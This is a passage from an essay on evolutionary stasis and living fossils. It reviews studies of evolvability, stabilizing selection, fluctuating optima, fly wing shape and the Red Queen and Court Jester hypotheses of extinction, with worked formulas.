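In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) tested whether selection for an old function makes a new one harder to evolve. They put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into bacteria and ran four rounds of mutation under strong, weak or no selection. Under strong selection they kept about the brightest 20 per cent of cells, and under weak selection they kept every cell that glowed above background level. They then selected all the populations for green light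 for another four rounds, keeping only the top 0.01 per cent of cells.

The strongly selected populations turned green first, even though the weakly selected populations had more genetic diversity. Only two mutations shifted the colour from yellow to green. Neither was more common in the strongly selected populations when the green phase began, but both then spread fastest there.

Proteins gained an average of 0.84 amino acid changes per round, so a protein with a useful mutation usually picked up harmful ones too. Strong selection had favoured mutations that helped the protein fold correctly, and well-folded proteins tolerated harmful mutations better. When Zheng and colleagues added random mutations after the yellow phase, cells that glowed greener than those with the original protein were 3.8 times as common in the strongly selected populations as in the weakly selected ones, and 326 times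 as common as in those without selection. They estimate that robustness accounted for more than three quarters of the folding mutations' benefit to green fluorescence.

This is good evidence that a robust phenotype can help a new one evolve, and that being well adapted to an old function need not reduce the capacity to evolve a new one. It is less informative about living fossils. Strong selection in the experiment favored ever brighter yellow, whereas a lineage that keeps its form is more likely to be under selection for a middle value. The mutation rate was also extremely high. In an animal like a gar, a useful mutation would seldom arrive together with several harmful ones, so tolerance of harmful mutations would matter less. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether strong selection has the same advantage when mutations are rare.

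### Fixed parts that let others vary

Robustness in one part of an animal can make change easier in another part. In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, Gerhart and Kirschner (2007) argue that most new animal traits since the Cambrian, when most major animal groups appear in the fossil record, came from using old components in new ways. These components have hardly changed, and include the machinery for copying DNA, the cell's internal skeleton and the pathways cells use to signal to each other. By their count, 79 per cent of mouse genes retain sequences from before the Cambrian, and the protein actin is 91 per cent identical in yeast and humans.

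Gerhart and Kirschner think that conserved processes make change easier, even though most mutations in their components are lethal, because the processes adjust to whatever is around them. Their best example is the evolution of wings from forelimbs. When a mutation lengthens a bone in the limb, the muscles do not need matching mutations, because muscle cells position themselves in relation to the bone wherever it is. More nerves grow out from the spinal cord than the limb needs, and those that reach a muscle survive while the others shrink back. Blood vessels grow towards any tissue that is short of oxygen. A change in the bones alone can therefore produce a working limb.

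They also point to what they call weak linkage, in which a simple signal sets off a complicated response that the cells can already carry out. In a vertebrate embryo, for example, a small group of cells triggers the formation of the nervous system in nearby cells by blocking a signal that had kept them from becoming nerve tissue. The group doesn't need to supply instructions for building nerves. A mutation that moves or strengthens the triggering signal can change where a complex structure forms without changing how it is built.

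The theory synthesizes findings in developmental biology, but it doesn't measure how much extra variation the conserved processes allow. It also can't explain why some lineages keep their form, because coelacanths share most of these processes with the fish whose descendants moved onto land, and with *Foreyia* and *Rieppelia*, the Triassic coelacanths with enlarged heads and shortened bodies. But if Gerhart and Kirschner are right, an animal can change a great deal because some of its parts stay the same, much as a regime might keep fixed goals by staying flexible about means.

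### Bacteria that had to keep changing

Natural selection can increase evolvability if lineages that fail to change die out. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other makes none. Each lineage had to evolve repeatedly from one form to the other and back. The researchers restarted it from a single colony each time, so it had to produce the next form by a new mutation. They replaced any lineage that failed to do this within the time limit with a copy of one that had succeeded.

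The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the surviving lineages had lost the use of a DNA repair gene, which raised their mutation rate across the whole genome at least 300-fold. In the fourth group, the general mutation rate stayed the same, but one short stretch of a single gene evolved to be extremely prone to mutation.

That stretch was a sequence of seven DNA letters. When bacteria copy repeated DNA, the copying machinery sometimes slips and adds or drops a repeat. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so an extra seven-letter copy shifts the grouping of every letter after it. The extra copy disabled the gene, and the cell started to make cellulose. Dropping that copy restored the gene and switched the cell back. Each added copy made further slips more likely, and with six copies the mutation rate at this spot was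 about 10,000 times the original. As these mutations took over, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

The bacteria got there without foresight. Earlier mutations had raised the gene's activity about 30-fold, and they had spread because they produced the form needed at the time. Greater activity happened to make the DNA more likely to slip. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) goes too far in presenting the experiment as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. The bacteria became better at switching between two forms that their ancestors had already produced dozens of times. They also became more likely to pick up other useful mutations. Among switches to the form without cellulose, 21 per cent of those made through the repeat came with extra mutations, compared with 6 per cent of the rest, and some of the extra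 mutations raised the cells' fitness. The researchers' explanation, which also requires no foresight, is that lineages that switched early had more time left to adapt in other ways.

Barnett and colleagues call their set-up contrived and say that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature. They think it is most likely in disease-causing microbes, which have to get past one immune defence after another. Many of these microbes have similar mutation-prone sequences.

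By the same reasoning, nothing preserves the ability to change quickly in a constant environment, because no lineage there dies from failing to change. A gene that keeps switching to the wrong form only does harm, and selection within the population should remove it. Like Ikeda and colleagues' model, this suggests that a lineage in a steady habitat should become less ready to change over time, though none of these experiments tested this on an animal that has kept its form.

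A lineage that is less ready to evolve can still do so. Even in the successful group, the lineages kept falling back to a single copy of the seven-letter sequence while the time limits were generous. Barnett and colleagues then took bacteria with one extra copy, cut the population size 30-fold and required them to switch every day. Within ten switches, the surviving lineages averaged eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

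## Stabilizing selection and steady habitats

Even a lineage that is slow to produce new forms will produce some over 100 million years, so for its body to stay the same, something probably has to keep removing them. Stabilizing selection does this by favouring individuals close to the optimum, the best value of a trait. Most biologists accept it as the usual cause of stasis. But the optimum depends on conditions, which change, so we also need to explain why the optimum stays where it is.

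### How far a trait should move

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with the formula

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference in the trait's average between the parents of the next generation and the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance among individuals that is additive genetic variance. R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

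Suppose h² is 0.4, the median for body-part lengths in the estimates Pélabon and colleagues collected, and the parents exceed the average by 0.01 standard deviations. The response is then 0.004 standard deviations per generation. A field biologist would struggle to detect this, but over 1,000 generations it would move the trait by 4 standard deviations. The average animal would then be larger than all but about one in 30,000 members of the original population.

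Traits also change without selection, because chance affects which individuals breed. If many lineages start out the same and drift for t generations, the variance among their averages is

Var = h²σ²t / N_e

where σ is the standard deviation within a population and N_e is the effective population size. With h² = 0.4, a million generations and N_e = 10,000, the variance is 40σ², so lineages typically end up about 6 standard deviations from where they started. Coelacanths have had about 1.2 million generations since the Cretaceous, enough for a drift of about 7 standard deviations in a population of that size.

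Real lineages usually change much less. Estes and Arnold (2007), in *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, analysed 2,639 measurements of change in nature, over intervals from one generation to ten million, and found an average of 0.84 standard deviations per million generations. Steady selection as weak as in the first example would produce a change of 4,000 standard deviations over a million generations. This mismatch is called the paradox of stasis. Populations have plenty of heritable variation and often change quickly over a few generations, but the changes don't accumulate. Stasis is relative, as *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* points out. Traits do change over geological time, but far less than short-term evolution would suggest.

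### Whether the variation runs out

One way out of the paradox is to doubt the variation. Hansen and Houle, in *Evolvability, Stabilizing Selection, and the Problem of Stasis*, warn that a high heritability does not show that a trait can change quickly. The selection differential equals V_P × β, where V_P is the total variance of the trait and β is how steeply fitness rises with the trait. Heritability is V_A / V_P. Putting both into the breeders' formula gives

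R = (V_A / V_P) × V_P β = V_A β

The total variance cancels out, so the response to selection depends on the additive genetic variance, not on heritability, which is its share of the total. The mean-scaled measure, I_A = V_A / μ², leaves out the total variance and can reverse a ranking based on heritability. In Pélabon and colleagues' figures, traits such as fertility and lifespan have about half the heritability of traits of body form (0.18 against 0.37) but nearly four times the evolvability (0.86 per cent per generation against 0.23).

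Lengths, which matter most for skeletons, have a median evolvability of only 0.10 per cent. Even so, if selection on a length were as strong as selection on fitness itself, the length would double in 715 generations, or about 39,000 years for a coelacanth.

Fly wings are a harder test because they have changed so little. *Drosophila*, the fruit fly genus, is at least 50 million years old, and its wings vary about tenfold in length. Yet Hansen and Houle compared 22 of its species and found that, after adjusting for size, the wing veins met in nearly the same places. The variation needed to move them exists, since Kenneth Weber's breeding experiments shifted various measures of wing shape by up to 20 standard deviations in fairly few generations.

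A population under selection for that long would eventually have to rely on new mutations. Mutation adds unusually little variation to fly wings, enough for a change of about 0.0002 per cent per generation under the same strong selection. At that rate a wing measurement would take roughly 350,000 generations to double, or 35,000 years at ten generations a year (Hansen and Houle give a shorter estimate). This rate is slow for a fly, but still over a thousand times too fast to explain 50 million years of stasis.

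Populations do sometimes lack the right variants. Hansen and Houle cite plants on soils polluted with heavy metals, where some populations evolved tolerance but those with no variation in tolerance did not. More generally, variation may exist but be unusable because of pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, so changing one trait damages others. This harm is sometimes small. Weber also bred flies for flight performance in a wind tunnel. After 100 generations, performance had risen by more than 30 standard deviations, while competitive fitness had fallen by only about 6 per cent, though with a wide margin of error.

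All this arithmetic concerns sizes and proportions. A shortage of usable variation is still a reasonable explanation for why coelacanths gained so few new structures, but a poor one for their static body outline.

### An optimum that moves within limits

Estes and Arnold tested which of six models could produce the evolutionary changes recorded in 44 sources, covering organisms from plankton to horned dinosaurs. They plotted the measurements against time, drew an ellipse around 99 per cent of them, and checked whether each model stayed inside it with realistic values for heritability, population size and strength of selection.

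Drift models predicted too little change over short intervals and too much over long ones. Even with heritability set extremely low, they predicted more change than the fossils showed. Models in which the optimum wandered without limit, or moved steadily in one direction, also failed to fit the data.

The model that fitted starts with the optimum some distance from the population's average. Selection then closes the gap:

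d_t = d_0 × exp[−h²σ²t / (ω² + σ²)]

Here d_0 is the initial distance, d_t is the distance left after t generations, and ω is the width of the fitness curve, so a small ω means strong selection. With Estes and Arnold's central values (h² = 0.4 and ω² = 3.2σ²), the population covers half the distance in about seven generations and 99 per cent in about 50, then stays at the optimum. The model matched the data if the optimum had moved by about 0.3 to 6 standard deviations. Estes and Arnold conclude that optima move, but within fixed limits.

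This explains how the same lineage can change rapidly over decades but very little over a million years. It is weaker evidence about living fossils, since ten million generations is only ten million years for an animal that breeds annually. Kaplan (2008), in *The Paradox of Stasis and the Nature of Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, also objects that Estes and Arnold identified a pattern but not the process behind it. This seems right. If a trait stays within limits because its optimum does, we still need to know what limits the optimum. An account of a lasting regime would have the same gap if it attributed the regime's fixed aims to the removal of dissenters without explaining why the definition of dissent stayed the same.

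### Rare bursts after a million years

*The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) combined data on vertebrate body size from field studies, fossils and comparisons between living species. Over intervals of up to about a million years, differences in size stayed within limits that did not widen with time. From one million to 360 million years, the differences grew with time. The best-fitting model combined constant small fluctuations with rare, large bursts of change.

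Uyeda and colleagues tentatively suggest that the fluctuations occur within an adaptive zone, a broad way of life that suits a limited range of forms, and that a burst occurs when a lineage moves permanently into another zone. The biologist Jerry Coyne doubted this explanation in *Want evolutionary change wait a million years* (2011), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, and wanted the pattern tested on traits other than body size.

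Another study, which two of its researchers summarise in TheScienceBreaker's *The sudden sprints of evolution*, looked for sudden jumps in 66 groups of vertebrates with almost 10,000 species. Models with jumps fitted best in about a third of the groups, and the jumps came roughly once every ten million years. If they struck every lineage at random at that rate, the chance of escaping them for 100 million years would be

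e^(−100/10) ≈ 1 in 22,000

The chance of escaping bursts for the 66 million years since the last known coelacanth fossils would be about 1 in 740. These figures are crude, since the rate surely differs between groups and many jumps may be small. Even so, ordinary stasis is not enough to explain a living fossil, because most lineages keep their form for a million years. A lineage that keeps its form for 100 million years has also avoided the bursts, either through unusual luck or because its adaptive zone lasted unusually long.

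### Selection that changes from year to year

Direct evidence of stabilizing selection in wild populations is surprisingly thin for a process that is supposed to be so common. Of the 355 estimates in the database that Estes and Arnold used, only a little over 60 per cent indicated stabilizing selection. Most of the others indicated selection against intermediate trait values.

James Stroud and colleagues (2023) suggested a reason after spending several years catching, marking and recapturing hundreds of small lizards called anoles. Selection changed substantially over short periods, often with no obvious change in the environment, but added up to stabilizing selection. Co-author Brian Langerhans told NC State that a separate study of Darwin's finches, published at about the same time, had reached a very similar conclusion.

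A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let z be a lizard's leg length, measured from the population's average, and suppose that the optimum is at +a in one year and −a in the next. The logarithm of fitness is −(z − a)²/(2ω²) in the first year and −(z + a)²/(2ω²) in the second. The average over both years is

−(z² + a²) / (2ω²)

which is highest at z = 0. In the first year selection favours longer legs and in the second it favours shorter ones, so a biologist who studied either year alone would report directional selection. Over both years, lizards with average legs do best.

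The result depends on the fluctuations staying centred on the same value. If the centre moved by 0.01 standard deviations every thousand generations, nobody could detect it in a few years of fieldwork, but it would move 1,000 standard deviations in 100 million generations. The lizard results show how selection can hold a form steady even when it rarely looks stabilizing. They don't show that it could do so for as long as a living fossil has lasted.

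Immigration can also slow change. Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026) followed the number of eggs laid by neighbouring populations of great tits. The number evolved in the direction that selection favoured, but by less than predicted, and immigration accounted for much of the shortfall. This may solve the paradox for some local populations, but it cannot explain why a whole species stays the same, because a species receives few immigrants from outside.

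### Evolvability and the size of fluctuations

Fluctuating optima may also explain why traits with more heritable variation have diverged more, a pattern that at first seems to support the idea of missing variation. Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, found this pattern in living populations and species and in 589 fossil series from 150 lineages. Differences in evolvability accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in divergence among populations, 12 per cent among species and 37 per cent among fossil series.

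A simple shortage of variation cannot explain why the fossils changed so little. The median change in the fossil series was 5 per cent, and moderate selection on a trait of moderate evolvability could produce a change of that size in 29 generations, but the median gap between fossil samples was about 35,000 years.

Holstad and colleagues propose that optima fluctuate so quickly that populations cannot keep up. In their model the variance of the trait's average over time is

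D = V × r / (r + α)

where V is the variance of the optimum, α is the rate at which the optimum returns to its central value, and r is the rate at which the population follows it. The rate r is proportional to evolvability. The table uses values from their own example, in which the optimum gets halfway back to its centre in 30 years and a generation lasts one year.

| Evolvability | r | α | Trait's variance as a share of the optimum's |
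|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056% | 0.0023 | 0.023 | 9% |
| 0.56% (the median) | 0.023 | 0.023 | 50% |
| 5.6% | 0.23 | 0.023 | 91% |

In this model, a trait with little heritable variation lags behind its optimum and fluctuates less. Even an extremely evolvable trait moves no further than its optimum does, so the optimum determines whether the trait ends up at a new value.

The fossil series also show how little change accumulates. As the interval between two samples grows, the apparent yearly rate of change falls almost in proportion. Holstad and colleagues' estimate implies that an interval 10,000 times as long would contain only about 1.3 times as much change. It would contain 100 times as much under drift and 10,000 times as much under steady directional selection.

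Their longest interval is 7.6 million years, which is also well short of 100 million. They acknowledge that rapid fluctuations cannot explain why evolvability predicts how fast fly wings evolve over many millions of years. In fly wings, some longer-lasting limit on variation may act alongside selection.

### Selection on fly wings

Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, tested the role of selection more directly. They put single flies in vials with a mate and a rival of the same sex, counted the offspring of each, and measured the wings of the flies they were studying. Among the 1,806 flies with complete records, those with wing shapes far from the average had fewer offspring, and the effect was about ten times as strong in males as in females.

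They then asked whether selection of this strength could explain how similar wings are across the whole fruit fly family. Drift pushes species apart and selection pulls them back, and the variance among species should settle at

G / (2αN_e)

where G is the additive genetic variance and α is now the strength of stabilizing selection. With the measured selection, an effective population size of 140 would produce the variance seen among real species, and the margin of error allows sizes up to about 5,000. Without stabilizing selection, the population would have to be nearly 20 million.

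Brändén and De Lisle used *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose effective population size exceeds a million by some estimates. In a population that large, the same selection would leave about 7,000 times less variance among species than actually exists. So selection is strong enough to keep wing shape from changing much, and may be so strong that species could differ as much as they do only if the optimum moved a little. Brändén and De Lisle doubt that all flies have shared a single best wing shape.

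Brändén and De Lisle conclude that selection was probably not acting on the wings. The flies hardly needed to fly in their vials, and their population had spent more than 500 generations in the laboratory. Another 29 flies lacked crossveins, like those Waddington bred, and had no measurable loss of fitness, though a sample that small could miss a moderate loss. The researchers think the genes that alter wing shape also affect other traits, and that selection on those traits removes the variants. If they are right, the conditions that hold a form steady may lie inside the animal, and its habitat could change a good deal without moving the optimum.

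### How a habitat could hold an optimum still

For traits that do depend on the outside world, the best-known proposal is habitat tracking. When the climate warms, a species can move towards the poles or to higher ground and stay in the conditions it already suits, so selection on it changes little. Hansen and Houle object that this moves the problem from the body to behaviour, since the preference for the old habitat must remain the best one. New behaviour can also expose a species to new selection, as when an animal starts to eat a new food.

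Individuals leave the most offspring in the habitat that suits them, so most of the population's genes have passed through selection there. Variants that would help in marginal habitats have less influence, which may help to keep a species in its old habitat. This works only while the main habitat remains common. If it shrinks and a marginal one grows, the same process favours change.

The evolutionary biologist George Williams suggested that a few combinations of conditions exist somewhere at all times, while others come and go. Species that adapt to the temporary ones die out with them, and the fossil record fills up with forms adapted to the lasting ones. This would produce stasis even if evolution often led to new forms. If he is right, a long-lived form should also repeatedly give rise to odd, short-lived offshoots. Sticklebacks may be an example, since a stable marine form has repeatedly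 colonised fresh water and produced new forms there. Hansen and Houle think fly wings do not fit this prediction.

The coelacanths *Foreyia* and *Rieppelia* fit the prediction rather well. These odd Triassic fish left no known descendants, while the usual coelacanth form continued elsewhere. But one cluster of strange species in 400 million years is weak evidence of a pattern, even if others remain undiscovered.

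Deep water, caves and temporary pools are the obvious candidates for lasting habitats. They shelter species from physical change, and some may also shelter them from enemies. But a steady habitat preserves a form only if that form already suits it. Caves are always dark, for example, and the river fish that colonised them in Mexico lost their eyes.

### *Latimeria*, tadpole shrimps and two counterexamples

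*Latimeria* lives in moderately deep water, where conditions vary little, and some biologists have linked its slow way of life to this. The explanation may hold for *Latimeria* but not for coelacanths in general. Cavin and Alvarez point out that its Mesozoic relatives lived in many marine and freshwater habitats unlike the deep slopes where coelacanths live now. The giant *Mawsonia*, which hardly changed in tens of millions of years, lived in brackish and fresh water in what are now South America, Africa and North America. *Trachymetopon*, another giant, lasted about 30 million years in the seas over Europe. Cavin and Alvarez conclude that stable conditions are not enough to explain the slow change, and favour long generations as the explanation instead.

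The ancestors of *Latimeria* must have entered deep water at some point, and the move should have shifted some of their trait optima. The changes in body outline, jaw and swim bladder since the Cretaceous are what one would expect from such a move, but nobody can date it without Cenozoic fossils. The weak link between plate movements and rates of coelacanth evolution also fits the idea that new habitats speed up change. On this evidence, steady deep water could explain the lineage's slow change over part of its recent past at most.

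Tadpole shrimps are a better case for a lasting habitat because each generation goes through much the same sequence in a temporary pool. The pool fills with rain, warms up, loses oxygen and dries out, sometimes within weeks. The eggs survive in dry mud, and wind or animals can carry them to other pools. When the climate shifts, eggs that land in suitable pools hatch and the rest die, so the species' range can move with its habitat. Living in the same kind of pool could have kept selection on the body similar since the Triassic.

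The argument is plausible but indirect, since the pools that tadpole shrimps lived in long ago may have differed in ways that left no trace in the rocks. Quillworts are a reason for caution, because they have kept much the same form in both temporary pools and nutrient-poor lakes, so a shared form need not mean a shared habitat.

Fly wings are the clearest counterexample. *Drosophila* species live in rainforests and deserts, in temperate and tropical climates, and their larvae feed on rotting fruit, flowers, fungi or carrion. Males of different species also use their wings differently in courtship. Yet the arrangement of the wing veins has hardly changed, and the more than 22,000 species in the larger group that includes *Drosophila* mostly share it. Tracking a single habitat cannot explain this, because the flies didn't stay in one. Selection through the side effects of genes is a better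 explanation, and it might apply to the skeleton of *Mawsonia* too, though nobody can test that.

### Inferring the habitat from the animal

Explaining stasis by a steady habitat can easily become circular. A biologist may say that tadpole shrimps stayed the same because their niche, the set of conditions and resources they depend on, was stable, and then cite their unchanged form as evidence of that stability. Hansen and Houle doubt that biologists can describe a niche precisely enough to test whether it has stayed the same.

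Sediments can help with this problem because they can show whether an animal lived in a river, a lagoon or the open sea, independently of its shape. The habitat explanation failed for *Mawsonia* on this kind of evidence. It may still hold if *Mawsonia* hunted in the same way wherever it lived, and if a fish's skeleton depends more on how it hunts than on how salty the water is. To test that, researchers would have to specify beforehand which conditions matter for which characters, and then compare many lineages from steady and changing habitats, including lineages that changed or died out.

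The other solution is to measure selection directly, as Brändén and De Lisle did, and calculate how similar related species should be. This also avoids inferring selection from the stasis it is supposed to explain, though it still assumes that selection was much the same in the past. Such an experiment is hardly possible with a rare fish that takes 50 years to mature, but would be far easier with tadpole shrimps, which are small, mature within weeks and grow well in tanks.

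## The Red Queen: extinction among evolving rivals

A pool may fill and dry in the same way for 200 million years, but conditions for the animals in it change if other species evolve. Predators can become faster, parasites can find new ways to infect, and competitors can get better at finding the same food. A lineage that keeps its form might then fall behind even in a stable climate and habitat.

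The best-known version of this idea comes from Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago. The fossils he analysed for a 1973 paper suggested that old and young species were about equally likely to die out. He had expected the risk to rise with age, as *Do species age?* recounts.

### Van Valen's survivorship curves

Van Valen used the durations of about 25,000 taxa, which are named groups of organisms such as species, genera or families. Within each larger group, he counted how many taxa had lasted at least a given time and plotted the counts against time. The vertical scale was logarithmic, so each halving of the count took up the same distance. In most groups the points fell close to a straight line. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* gives the example of extinct families of brachiopods, shellfish that look like clams. Of these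 families, 180 lasted at least 10 million years, but only four lasted more than 250 million.

A straight line on this kind of plot means that the risk of extinction doesn't depend on age. Suppose that every taxon has the same chance λ of dying out per million years. If N taxa are left at time t, their number changes at the rate

dN/dt = −λN

and the share that survives to age t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

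The natural logarithm of S(t) is −λt, which plots as a straight line with a slope of −λ. The chance that a taxon of age t survives for another million years is

S(t + 1) / S(t) = e^(−λ)

The result does not depend on the age t. The line would get steeper if the risk rose with age and level off if old taxa were safer.

For the brachiopod families, the two counts give λ = ln(180/4) / 240, or about 0.016 per million years. At that rate, half of any set of families would die out within about 44 million years (ln 2 / λ). A family that had already lasted 250 million years would have an even chance of lasting another 44 million, the same as a family that had just appeared.

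Van Valen called this the law of constant extinction. It applies within groups that live in similar ways, and the rate differs between groups. Early trilobites, for instance, died out about twice as fast as late ones, according to *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010).

The law's name is a little misleading. In a later paper, *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen accepted that extinction rates vary over time and claimed only that a taxon's risk does not depend on its age. If a disaster kills half of all families, old and young alike, the extinction rate jumps, but old families are no safer than new ones. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life objects that extinction rates have varied enormously over the history of life, as mass extinctions show, but this is consistent with the law. A better objection is that the law has exceptions, such as sharks and rays, whose risk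 does change with age according to a University of Zurich study reported by Nautilus.

A straight line also does not show that every taxon in a group faces the same risk. Suppose that half the taxa die out at 10 per cent per million years and half at 20 per cent. After 20 million years, the average risk among the survivors would have fallen from 15 per cent to 11 per cent, because more of the high-risk taxa would have died out. But only about 8 per cent of the taxa would survive that long, so the bend in the line would be hard to see. Van Valen found in simulations that the combined line still looked nearly straight when two equally common kinds of taxa differed in risk by a factor of less than about three. He also noted that living taxa often include a few that are older than a single extinction rate would predict. A group could therefore contain some unusually durable lineages and still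 appear to follow the law.

### The zero-sum explanation

The law is surprising because selection should make species better adapted over time. The badly adapted ones should also die out first, which would leave the older survivors safer on average. Van Valen argued that a species' surroundings get worse as fast as the species improves, because its rivals are improving too.

Species that live in similar ways draw on the same limited resources, so if one gets better at obtaining food, less is left for the others. Van Valen treated this as a zero-sum game, in which every gain for one player is an equal loss for the rest. Each species may do well for a while, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Occam's Typewriter explains that the threats also have to be of different kinds. If there were only one kind, it would remove the species vulnerable to it and leave the rest safe from then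 on.

Van Valen named this the Red Queen hypothesis after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". In its original form, the hypothesis holds that evolution in some species puts pressure on others, and their responses put pressure on the first species in turn, even if the climate and landscape stay the same.

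The straight line is weak evidence for this explanation because many other processes would produce the same line. Suppose that rivals cause extinctions at a constant rate λ_r and that physical shocks, such as droughts and volcanic eruptions, independently cause them at a constant rate λ_p. The share of taxa that survives is

S(t) = e^(−λ_r t) × e^(−λ_p t) = e^(−(λ_r + λ_p)t)

The slope gives only the sum of the two rates, so rivals could account for nearly all of it or none of it. To find out how much they contribute, biologists need evidence about the causes of extinction, which more survivorship curves will not provide.

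### Mammal species and their ranges

Van Valen and most later researchers tested the law on mammal genera and families, although species compete most directly. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on mammal species from a worldwide fossil database covering the past 66 million years. For each order, such as rodents or carnivores, she checked whether the survivorship curve best fitted an extinction risk that stayed constant, rose or fell with age.

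Constant extinction risk fitted best in 16 of the 19 orders with enough data on species, including the six largest. In the other three, which included armadillos and hyraxes, risk seemed to rise with a species' age, but these orders have few fossils. The slopes for the six largest orders were also similar, so their species died out at comparable rates. The test only picks the best of three simple curves, so it does not rule out small departures from constant risk.

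Žliobaitė then analysed geographic range in a similar way, plotting for each order the share of species whose ranges had ever grown beyond a given width. In most orders this also gave a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A species with a range 10 kilometres wide was as likely to reach 11 kilometres as a species with a range 1,000 kilometres wide was to reach 1,001. A large range therefore did not help a species expand further.

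The line was straighter for width than for area, which suggests that species expand mainly from the edges of their ranges. If a square range of width w grows by one kilometre, it gains

(w + 1)² − w² = 2w + 1

square kilometres. A range 10 kilometres wide gains 21 square kilometres, or 21 per cent of its area, while one 100 kilometres wide gains 201, or only 2 per cent. The bigger the range, the less each step adds in proportion.

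Humans and their extinct relatives were an exception, since species with large ranges seemed more likely to expand further. This pattern may be an artefact, because the fossils are few and researchers may have divided them into too many species.

Žliobaitė considers her results consistent with the Red Queen hypothesis, but they don't show that competition stopped the ranges from growing. She cites earlier studies in which species with larger ranges were less likely to die out, so a lineage becomes safer by occupying more space, not by getting older. That makes it harder to explain how living fossils that were once widespread survive in small areas.

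### Rivals that hold each other in place

Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, reject most of Van Valen's explanation, although they agree that other organisms are an important source of selection. One of their objections is that life is not a zero-sum game, because when the total supply of resources grows, one species can gain without another losing. Phosphate, a nutrient that limits how much can grow in seawater, has been nearly seven times as concentrated there since the start of the Cretaceous as it was before. Species also increase one another's resources, as when seabirds carry nutrients to land in their droppings.

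This is a good objection to a strict zero-sum rule over the whole history of life, but it is less convincing over a few million years, because resources could be nearly fixed for that long even if they grew over hundreds of millions of years.

Their other main objection is that rivalry usually doesn't cause continuous change. They tested this with a simple game in which three species each have one trait, such as size or speed. A change in one species' trait pushes each of the other two traits in the same or the opposite direction. There are six such influences, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible games. Only three games made all three species keep changing in one direction, as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts. In eight, some species kept changing but the one that had started the process did not. In the remaining 53, every trait either stayed the same or moved back and forth.

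The game treats all influences as equally strong, and nobody knows how common each of the 64 patterns is in nature, so the game can't support Vermeij and Roopnarine's conclusion that fewer than 5 per cent of three-species interactions fit the Red Queen. It does show that opposing pressures from several rivals can hold a trait in place, so a lineage surrounded by evolving rivals need not change its body to survive. Lions and hyenas may be a real example. They have fought each other in Africa for about three million years, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, and neither has changed much in form.

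### The Court Jester

The main alternative explanation is that changes in the physical world cause most extinctions. The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named this view the Court Jester hypothesis in 2001, because climate and geology change as unpredictably as a jester's behaviour. On this view, species mostly keep their form until a large physical change drives them extinct or splits them into isolated populations, some of which become new species.

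Elisabeth Vrba had already proposed a specific version, the turnover-pulse hypothesis. When the climate changes, species first move to follow the conditions that suit them. If those conditions become rare, populations shrink into small refuges, where some die out and others evolve into new species. Many unrelated groups should therefore show bursts of extinction and new species at about the same time.

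There is good evidence that living things, with the major exception of humans, seldom drive whole species extinct. Vermeij and Roopnarine report that the clear cases come mainly from islands and lakes, usually after people introduced species from elsewhere. On continents and in the oceans, introduced species rarely if ever eliminated native ones, because the natives could survive in places where the newcomers never arrived or did poorly. Palaeontologists have also found few cases in the fossil record of one group outcompeting and replacing another.

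Many biologists think both hypotheses are right, but on different scales. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life describes a 2018 proposal by Luke Strotz and colleagues that the Red Queen operates among local populations over short periods, while the Court Jester operates across whole regions and many groups at once. This fits the evidence fairly well, since biologists can watch parasites and hosts evolve within a few years, and the largest extinctions coincide with major physical changes.

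Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017), in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, suggest instead that competition and environmental change matter at different stages of a taxon's life. Most taxa begin rare, spread to a peak and then shrink until they disappear. Using fossils of large mammals, the researchers calculated what share of genera peaked in each period and what share died out. They measured competition by the average number of genera at each site, and environmental change by the height of the animals' teeth, which reflects how productive the vegetation was. The table gives the correlations.

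| Region | Periods | Peak and competition | Peak and environment | Extinction and competition | Extinction and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 18 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Europe | 13 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Turkana Basin, eastern Africa | 6 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

In North America and Europe, the peak of a genus correlated with competition, and its final extinction correlated more with the environment. Rivals might stop a genus from spreading and start its decline, and a physical shock might then wipe it out once it is rare. At Turkana, both factors instead correlate strongly with both stages, but six periods are too few to tell us much. Žliobaitė and colleagues compared the correlations with those from simulated random histories, which is sensible with so few data, but correlations still cannot prove what caused a decline.

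If they are right, rivals may have made a lineage vulnerable to the climate, so it is misleading to ask which of the two killed it.

### Worms that could only fertilize themselves

Laboratory experiments can show directly whether an enemy's evolution is dangerous. In 2011 Levi Morran and colleagues kept populations of the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* with *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that infects and kills it. Some populations could reproduce only by self-fertilization, while others could also outcross, which means mating with another individual.

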